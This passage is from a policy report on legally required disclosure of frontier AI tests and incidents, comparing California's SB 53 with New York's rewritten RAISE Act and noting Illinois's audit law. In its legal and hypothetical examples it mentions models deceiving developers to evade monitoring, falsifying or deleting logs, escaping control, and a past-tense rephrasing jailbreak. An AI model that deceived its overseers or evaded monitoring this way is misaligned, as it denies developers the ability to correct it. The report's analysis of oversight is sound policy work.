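# Mandatory disclosure of frontier AI evaluations and incidents: how the duties are narrowed in practice

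## What the duties cover and the points at which they can be narrowed

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable AI models to disclose how they tested those models and to report certain dangerous events involving them. Governments imposed similar duties on other industries long before. Drug companies report the results of clinical trials, makers of medical devices report malfunctions, and factories report the toxic chemicals they release. Regulators and the public can end up with much less information than the text of such a law suggests.

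### The models, the tests and the reports

The US state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Developers evaluate a model before they release it, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the main methods. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks. A harmful-capability evaluation tests for a particular dangerous skill, such as helping with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and look for ways to make the model misbehave. Developers commonly publish results of these tests in a system card, along with basic facts about the model's training and limitations. In an incident report,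 the developer tells an authority that a model has caused or nearly caused harm, and explains what happened and what the company did.

Governments compel these disclosures because developers hold most of the evidence about a model's training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and Bengio and colleagues note that the companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Journalists and competitors can uncover some of this information, but Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) point out in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that only a government can force organisations to disclose and make them use the same measures and timetable. Developers that share information voluntarily tend to do so on their own terms.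 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, marks one developer down for writing that it "may" engage with governments and will "aim to" share information with them, subject to confidentiality.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) into effect, describes legislators who must either act on poor evidence or wait while the risks grow. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out this approach, and used the phrase "trust but verify", before the law passed.

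Who receives a disclosure and how much of the evidence it contains matter separately. A system card is public but only a summary, while a developer could give a regulator the whole evaluation record, with its methods, results, failures and conclusions, and publish nothing. The gap between record and summary is wide in this field because test results depend heavily on test conditions. According to Bengio and colleagues, the outcome of a red-teaming exercise can change with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attacks it tries and the tools the model can use. They also warn that failing to find risks does not show that the risks are low. Readers therefore learn little from being told that testers found nothing serious unless they also learn how hard the testers looked.

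### Six points of narrowing

A disclosure duty can be narrowed at six points: whom it covers, which events or tests count, when the reporting period begins, what the report must contain, who may see it, and what happens if no report arrives. Legislators, regulators and developers share control over these points unevenly.

Legislators mostly decide who is covered, because the thresholds are usually written into the statute. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, a study of eighteen disclosure policies, found that the choice of who must disclose is nearly always a political fight. US nutrition labelling left out fast-food outlets and full-service restaurants, where Americans spent about half of their food budgets. A threshold based on the number of computing operations used in training misses the improvements developers can now make by giving a model more computing power while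 it answers. Regulators also make part of the decision. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the choices California makes as it implements SB 53.

The legislator defines which events count and the regulator may interpret that definition, but the developer, who is the first and sometimes the only one to know the facts, decides whether a given event fits. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes any alleged harm or near harm. The EU's term "serious incident" requires harm that has already occurred. California's "critical safety incident" mostly does too, but it also covers one kind of deception by a model that raises catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. There is also no agreement on whether the same failure recurring across many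 deployments of one model counts as one incident or many.

Developers have more discretion over tests than over incidents. A company that designs its own precautions also largely chooses which tests to run, and it cannot disclose tests it did not run. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) identifies another gap. If reporting is triggered by the release of new models, a company's internal use of a model, such as for AI research, may never appear in a report.

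A reporting deadline depends on how long the clock runs and what event starts it. Legislators or the drafters of official codes set the length, which ranges from 24 hours to 15 days in California and from 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Most of the room for delay comes from the starting event. If the clock starts when harm occurs, a developer that monitors poorly will miss the deadline. If it starts when the developer concludes that an event meets the legal definition, the developer controls its own deadline unless a regulator limits the time for reaching that conclusion. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also found that the European Commission's reporting template has fields for the start, end and detection of an incident but doesn't formally define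 them, so the "end" might be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

Regulators generally draft the form that developers fill in. The Commission's template requires little about causes at first and leaves the root cause to a final report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) prefers detailed categories from the outset, such as misuse, overreliance and human error. An early report with little detail is useful in an emergency, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may bring uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. Even a strict form leaves discretion over the figures. Fung, Graham and Weil describe a study of quarterly company accounts in which firms used the discretion that accounting rules allowed them, so that far more than expected reported earnings of exactly zero and almost none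 reported a small loss.

The legislator may first limit access by writing a public-records exemption, which shields government-held documents from public requests. The regulator then decides how much of the rest to publish, and the developer typically marks the passages it considers secret. US officials have collected vast amounts of information from companies over the decades, but Fung and colleagues (2004) observe that most of it stayed scattered in government files, even where the public had a right to it in principle. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accordingly has separate criteria for a legal duty to report incidents, for arrangements to share information or notify the public, and for official records, published since 2024, of how authorities received or handled specific incidents. A government can therefore meet the criterion for a reporting duty without having published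 any such records.

A developer can also narrow a duty in practice by not reporting at all. Legislators set the penalty, regulators decide whether to look for violations and pursue them, and the developer holds the evidence that a violation took place. Fung and colleagues argue that disclosure policies do not work without enforcement, because a company weighs the penalty against the chance of getting caught. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that an outsider with access only to the finished model can verify very little of what a developer has declared about its training data. Workers, vendors or customers who know that a declaration is false may have to prompt a check. The same presumably holds for incidents, which is one reason some governments protect whistleblowers.

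### A worked example

Suppose frontier models are involved in 200 incidents, large and small, in one year. The numbers in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Condition | Share that passes (invented) | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | | 200 |
| The duty covers the developer | 80% | 160 |
| The event meets the legal definition | 25% | 40 |
| The developer files a report, given the penalty for not filing | 75% | 30 |
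| The report arrives on time | 80% | 24 |
| The report contains enough to explain the cause | 75% | 18 |
| The public may see the report | one third | 6 |

No single step looks outrageous, but the public sees only 6 of the 200 incidents. Because the shares that pass each step multiply together, removing a step that passes a share *p* would multiply the final number by 1/*p*. If every report were filed on time, the number of public reports would rise by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, from 6 to 7.5. If the definition covered every event, it would rise by a factor of 1/0.25, or 4, from 6 to 24.

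The comparison understates the damage done by the definition. The 6 late reports still arrive, so the regulator has all 30 filed reports by the end of the year, but no reports exist for the 120 events that fell outside the definition. Lateness would do equal damage only if three in four reports came late and the late ones were worthless.

A late report can be as useless as a missing one, because a warning about an attack in progress may be worth nothing two weeks later. The example also treats all incidents as equally important and all shares as independent. If the 120 excluded events were trivial, the strict definition did little harm. But if companies are most reluctant to report their most serious failures, the missing reports do more harm than a simple count would show.

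### The case for limits

A disclosure duty with no limits would create problems of its own, the most familiar being the exposure of trade secrets. A detailed account of how a developer built a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars is valuable to its rivals. Bengio and colleagues accept intellectual property, competitive advantage and security as legitimate reasons for companies to say little about training data, but note that this can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

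Reports can also help attackers. Researchers have shown that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training, and anyone who reads a description of this trick can try it. Publishing an incident report that describes a similar trick before the developer has a fix would enable more people to use it.

Both arguments are relevant to who may see a report and how soon. They are much weaker as arguments for keeping it from a regulator, but they still have some force, because an office that stores the known weaknesses of every frontier model is a target for thieves and needs good security.

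Thresholds address a different concern, the number of reports. A wider duty means more work for companies and authorities, especially if officials must read each report by hand. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a proposal for systems to manage AI that acts on a user's behalf, lists filters against large numbers of spurious reports among the basic parts of any reporting scheme. Too many warnings can also make people less responsive to them. Fung, Graham and Weil describe the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002, which many people and organisations came to ignore.

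Some researchers whom Sidhu and colleagues cite instead want mandatory reporting of every incident and near miss, because harms that look insignificant individually can be severe in aggregate. A severity threshold applied to each event separately cannot catch such harms. Using a short form for minor events and a full one for grave events would address much of the objection about volume, though someone would have to sort the events.

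The remaining objection is that companies may stop looking for problems if they must report whatever their tests and monitoring find, because each further test carries some risk of bad publicity or a penalty. Keeping the reports confidential reduces that risk. A high reporting threshold does too, but findings below it go unreported. Legislators could instead require companies to test and monitor. US rules on toxic chemicals did this, and Fung, Graham and Weil report that many firms had to set up systems to measure their releases for the first time. A similar requirement is harder to write for AI because methods for measuring what a model can do remain immature and benchmarks vary widely in quality, whereas a factory can simply weigh a chemical. A law that prescribed particular tests today would probably include some poor ones.

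### Whether anyone can act on the information

A report can be on time, complete and public and still change nothing. Fung, Graham and Weil developed their theory of targeted transparency to explain when disclosure makes a difference. A targeted transparency policy compels organisations to give the public facts about particular products or practices, in a standard form that allows comparison, for a specific purpose such as reducing injuries. Weil, Graham and Fung write that governments turn to such policies when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. Calorie counts on American menus are one example of targeted transparency.

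The theory describes a cycle in which an organisation produces information and users notice it, weigh it and act on it. The organisation then notices and weighs their response, and changes its practices. A break at any step stops the process. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish a policy that has effects, meaning that people visibly behave differently, from one that is effective, meaning that the change significantly advances the policy's purpose. To be effective, a policy usually has to provide information that fits into decisions users and disclosers already make, when and where they make them.

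Their best case is the grading scheme in Los Angeles County, where restaurants have displayed an A, B or C in their windows since 1997. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. State schemes to disclose medical errors in hospitals did badly by comparison. Telling an error from an unavoidable bad outcome took investigation and expert judgement, few people witnessed errors, and most patients ignored the report cards and relied on their doctors, families and friends.

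Frontier AI looks more like the hospitals. Incidents are hard to classify, there are few witnesses, and probably not many people read a system card before they ask a chatbot a question. But if SB 53 exists to produce evidence for future policy, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say, the most important users of its disclosures are officials rather than customers. A confidential report to an official strictly falls outside targeted transparency, which presumes a broad audience. The cycle still applies, except that officials respond with legislation, an inspection or a hard question to the company, whereas customers respond through what they choose.

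It must then be clear what the user of a disclosure needs. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the distance between the goal of a disclosure law and the disclosures that would serve it. Another California law, on training data, requires developers to post high-level summaries of their datasets. A summary can show that a dataset contains personal information, but a person who wants to know whether a particular document is in it needs a different kind of access, such as a query that returns yes or no. Similarly, an official deciding whether to question a model's release needs the test conditions as well as the evaluation scores, and needs them before the release.

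## California: the reporting duties in SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its duties took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. Frontier developers must publish some facts about their models and send others in confidence to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. Several provisions were cut from the bill in the two months before he signed it.

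### From SB 1047 to the signed law

Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, describes the earlier bill as covering models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have needed safeguards and a way to shut a model down before training it. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance. The public and the Attorney General would have received redacted records, and the Attorney General could have requested unredacted ones.

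Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then convened the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations. This addressed the objection about evidence but did little about the one about model size, because SB 53 kept the same computing threshold.

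The July 2025 version of SB 53 required developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, including assessments of models they used only internally, and to report incidents to the Attorney General. At the July hearing Wiener accepted amendments that mostly made the bill stronger. They lowered the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50. They also added a 24-hour deadline for emergencies, an annual anonymized report on incidents, and yearly independent audits from 2030. A developer would also have had to report the first time a model reached a danger threshold the developer had set. One amendment narrowed the bill to companies with over $100 million in annual revenue.

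Lawmakers had cut back much of this by September 2025 "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis of *SB 53*, written for a hearing on 11 September. They dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers to $500 million and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended.

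Some late changes widened the duties. Frontier developers must now report incidents whatever their revenue. Large developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state can seek a penalty if they do not.

### What makes a risk catastrophic

The term "catastrophic risk" decides what goes into a framework, which test results a large developer must summarize and, in part, which incidents it must report. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must stand to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. All of that harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

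- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of any size). It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

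Two wording changes since July probably matter more than the casualty figure. The July text covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The signed text covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes a billion-dollar attack on a payment network in which a gang directs the model. The July text also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", a phrase the signed text omits. If a model acting alone stole $10 million from each of 150 banks over several months, the losses would total $1.5 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 150 separate incidents, none of them catastrophic.

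### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer must report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, if it "results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under the July version of the bill, theft alone triggered a report. If a rival government copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the signed law would not require the developer to tell the state until someone was injured or killed and the developer had connected that harm with the theft.

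The definition also includes harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". On a natural reading, the harm must itself reach the catastrophic threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. This is the only part of the definition under which property damage can make an event reportable.

Loss of control of a frontier model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. The July version of the bill also counted property damage. The statute does not define loss of control, so it is unclear whether ignoring an instruction for ten minutes is enough or whether the model must resist attempts to stop it.

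Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, so deceiving a customer or an outside company is not enough. The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is sensible because developers deliberately provoke deception to study it, and having to report every success would discourage the tests. The exception is also fairly narrow. If a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skill, the exception does not seem to apply, since that test had another purpose.

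After July, lawmakers added a stricter condition, that the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute gives no baseline for the increase, which could be measured against the developer's last assessment of the model or against the risk the model would pose if it were honest. A model that deletes log entries to hide a shortcut in a routine programming task has shown that it will deceive the people monitoring it. Whether it has also shown a greater risk of mass casualties depends on what else it can do. The developer knows most about that, and has a reason to conclude that the risk is no greater.

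The following hypothetical cases compare the July bill, as the committee amended it, with the signed law. They assume a large developer that both versions cover.

| Event | Reportable under the July bill | Reportable under the signed law |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | Yes | No |
| A model escapes its developer's control and destroys $200 million of a company's data | Yes | No, unless it also met the deception test |
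| A model falsifies logs during ordinary work to evade monitoring | Yes | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | No | No |
| A model reaches its developer's own danger threshold for the first time | Yes | No |
| A model escapes its developer's control and one person suffers an injury | Yes | Yes |

The law's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" more broadly than the reporting provisions do. Its definition covers all foundation models and includes unauthorized access to weights that damages property. The chapter protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of these incidents, so an employee's job may include incidents that the employer has no duty to report.

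### The two deadlines

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it, but the statute does not define discovery. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for companies' chief lawyers, advises them to define "discover" themselves. They could choose the day an engineer noticed the event or the day, possibly weeks later, when the legal department decided that it met the definition of a critical safety incident.

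The injury requirement further delays the reporting deadline. If thieves take a model's weights in January and somebody uses them to injure a person in June, the theft does not count as a critical safety incident until June.

A developer must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The committee proposed this rule in July because it doubted that the Attorney General could respond quickly enough, and gave the example of a model that had helped develop a bioweapon. The signed text may not cover that example, because the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents. Except in cases of deception, an event becomes a critical safety incident only after somebody has been injured or the damage has passed $1 billion. If a developer learns that a customer has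 used its model to make a pathogen but has not yet released it, the developer arguably has no incident to report despite the imminent danger, though most companies would surely call the police anyway.

An incident report can be very short. Cal OES's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but does not have to, so the state could receive only a first report, written before anyone understood the cause.

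### Test results and internal use

Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, secure unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. The July version of the bill required them to describe these "in specific detail". The signed law requires them to describe how they "approach" each subject, and that description could be as short as a paragraph or as long as fifty pages.

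When it deploys a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. The July version would have required the results themselves and the reasoning connecting the evidence to them. It would also have required developers to disclose how much access outside testers had before release, whether the testers were independent and what the developer had forbidden them to disclose. The signed law requires none of these details. Frontier developers below the revenue line need to publish only basic facts such as a contact channel, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A system card that contains the required information satisfies either duty.

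Using a model inside the company does not trigger a transparency report, because the California Legislature defined deployment as making a model available to a third party. The definition excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation.

For internal use, the law provides a confidential substitute. A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve the schedule, and the statute sets no maximum interval. A yearly summary might suit a company that seldom changes its internal models, but it would be nearly useless for one that replaces them every few weeks.

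The words "any assessment" do not by themselves require a developer to assess anything. The framework partly fills this gap, because the developer must describe in it how it assesses risks from internal use, and must then follow that description. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments on their websites. Developers now send summaries to Cal OES, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

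### Who may see the information

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, although the Attorney General could presumably demand the documents in a lawsuit.

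Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature said that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption has no expiry date, so it continues after the developer has fixed the problem and that reason no longer applies.

Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblower reports to legislators, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The committee had asked for such a report in July because otherwise only the Attorney General would have known about the incidents, and other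 decision-makers might have overlooked serious risks. But very few companies train models of this size, so if only one of them reports an incident in a given year, officials can hardly describe it in useful detail without revealing the company.

### Federal substitutes and penalties

Cal OES may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules. The federal requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal requirements instead, but failing to meet them violates California law. Cal OES must withdraw its approval if the federal rules become weaker.

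The clause spares companies from reporting the same event twice. But the federal rules do not have to require any report to California, so the state could end up enforcing a reporting duty without receiving the reports. Its annual report would also cover fewer incidents, because it includes only those Cal OES has reviewed. Separately, no provision of the act applies where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body.

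Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Penalties apply to missing documents, unreported incidents, failures to follow a published framework, and false statements about catastrophic risk, unless those statements were reasonable and made in good faith. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the percentage is lower for larger companies.

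The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents within the same deadlines, but face no penalty under this clause if they fail to report. Lawmakers extended the reporting duty to these companies the same summer they settled the penalties, and I can find no explanation for the mismatch in the committee's analyses.

### What Cal OES has built and what remains open

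When the Mondaq guide appeared, Cal OES had not yet released its reporting system and offered only contact details. By May 2026 it had opened a secure online portal, run through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES's web page for the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites developers and members of the public to submit reports in confidence. It lists two kinds of report, critical safety incidents and the periodic summaries of risk from internal use. The page repeats parts of the statute but does not explain when a developer has discovered an incident or what counts as materially increased risk.

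In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues name three choices that will shape how the law works: which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. The report's co-authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen, who now works at Cal OES.

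From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers. Only the Legislature can change the definitions, whereas the July bill would have let the Attorney General do so by regulation.

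Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer and may review those from the public. Because the law defines incidents so strictly, developers may send very few reports, and most of those Cal OES sorts through could come from members of the public who cannot see inside the companies. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will still need to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they do not expect SB 53 to settle the matter.

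### The case for a narrow law and the objections

Supporters of SB 53 wanted to gather evidence before adopting stricter rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency without freezing a technology of great economic and scientific value. Wiener's California State Senate press release likewise presents the bill as balancing risks and benefits, with redactions to protect intellectual property. Supporters also had a political reason to prefer a narrower bill, since Newsom had already vetoed a broader one.

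Lawmakers set the high threshold deliberately. Newsom's experts had advised them to focus on risks beyond those society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. That advice helps explain the exemption for publicly available information. In July the committee wrote approvingly that the threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". The Legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might need further legislation.

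Critics thought the Legislature had conceded too much. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized the late amendments that narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that law mainly protects reports of legal violations, and a dangerous decision at an AI company may not violate any law.

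The dispute over audits was mainly about whether there were enough competent auditors. People who commented on a draft of the experts' report had warned that the field was immature and lacked standards. The committee accepted this in July and postponed the audits until 2030, arguing that a known future requirement would help the market grow. It compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The September amendments removed the audits altogether, although postponing them had already addressed much of the objection. Newsom has since signed bills to create a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organizations.

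The arguments for a narrow law are weakest for the injury requirement. Concern for small companies supports a revenue threshold, but it does not explain why a company with billions in revenue may choose not to report stolen weights when no one is injured. Such thefts should be rare and a report takes a few lines, so the state would have little extra paperwork. The requirement also fits poorly with the Legislature's finding that incident reports should help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge. Lawmakers deleted the duty to report a newly crossed danger threshold, which would have served that purpose directly.

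After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI itself called for an amendment requiring companies to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company's proposed category covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, and does not mention death or injury. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom's recommendations of November 2026 include expanding incident reporting.

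## New York and Illinois: the rewritten RAISE Act and the audit law

New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that copy most of the text of California's SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started as a broader bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to change it, and three months later signed a replacement modelled on SB 53. Illinois adopted the same definitions in 2026 and added the yearly independent audit that California's lawmakers had dropped. Neither state's duties begin before 1 January 2027.

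### How Hochul rewrote a law she had signed

The governor of New York can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it. If she wants changes after the legislature has voted, she can agree on them with lawmakers, sign the bill as it stands and wait for the legislature to pass a second bill with those changes. New Yorkers call the second bill a chapter amendment because each new law becomes a numbered chapter of that year's statutes.

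The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Hochul signed it on 19 December. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She sought to fix this by bringing the text into line with California's. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

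The Assembly's print of the amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole article that the June bill created and replaces it with a new one. It also moves the start date from the ninetieth day after signature to 1 January 2027. That ninetieth day was 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, so the stricter version appears to have been in force for about a week.

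The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. The amendment also created a state oversight office with rulemaking power, which neither the June bill nor SB 53 had. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* lists an independent audit and whistleblower protections among the provisions the amendment removed, but the June bill contained neither. The final law still has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

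### The two definitions of a reportable incident

The June bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required developers to report a "safety incident". The replacement uses California's term, "critical safety incident", and California's definition.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
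| Model weights | Theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorized access or escape | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury |
| A model acting on its own | Autonomous behaviour that no user requested | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception | No separate category | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this |
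| Failed safeguards | Critical failure of technical or administrative controls | No separate category |
| Unauthorized use of a model | Reportable | No separate category |
| Evidence of danger required | "Demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", except where mass harm has occurred | "Materially increased catastrophic risk", for deception only |

The June bill required developers to report several kinds of event that showed mass harm had become more likely, even if nobody had been hurt. Suppose an intruder disables the safeguards that stop a model from giving advice on biological weapons, and the developer restores them before anyone gets useful help. This would probably have counted as a critical failure of controls under the June bill, but the final law does not require the developer to report it, because nobody was injured and the model did not deceive its developer.

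The June definition had faults too. AI agents routinely take steps that no user specifically requested, so the category of autonomous behaviour could have covered much of their ordinary operation. Only the condition about increased risk limited it, and the developer would have been the first to apply that condition. Hochul's complaint about specificity is therefore partly justified. The final law also covers some events that the June bill would have missed, because a single injury from loss of control is enough, even without proof of a wider danger.

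Still, lawmakers could have made the categories more precise without requiring an injury. As in California, the injury requirement fits poorly with the findings in which the legislature called for timely reports on "ongoing and emerging risks".

### Who must comply, when plans appear and what a violation costs

The June bill applied to large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. The final law drops the cost test and applies its fullest duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold California uses.

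The June bill's training-cost test and the final law's revenue test cover different companies. A well-funded start-up with no revenue that spent $300 million training a model would face every duty in the June bill, but only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer under the final law. A company with $600 million in revenue that trained a model for $80 million would face the full duties only under the final law. A cost threshold also exempts more powerful models as computing gets cheaper.

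The June bill also covered some smaller models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The bill treated the smaller model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The replacement has no such rule, so a distilled model counts only if it passes the general threshold of 10^26 operations.

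The June bill would have required a developer to publish its safety plan, with redactions, before deploying a model. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance, so a company would have had to publish the plan before its staff used a new model for ordinary office work. Under the final law, as in California, deployment means making the model available to a third party. Large developers must have a published framework from 1 January 2027, review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which is stricter than SB 53's requirement to describe how they approach it.

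Lawmakers removed two other provisions on evidence from the June bill. The first would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the testing procedure, and to keep those records for five years after they withdrew the model. The second would have let the Attorney General demand the safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required. Neither provision would have made the full evaluation record public, but the first would have ensured that the record existed if an investigator needed it two years after a model's release. The final law only requires developers to keep the unredacted text of whatever they redact.

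The amendment also removed the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. As in California, the Attorney General can seek these penalties only from large frontier developers.

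### The 72-hour clock and the confidential reports

A frontier developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger matters more because it doesn't depend on the company's lawyers reaching a conclusion.

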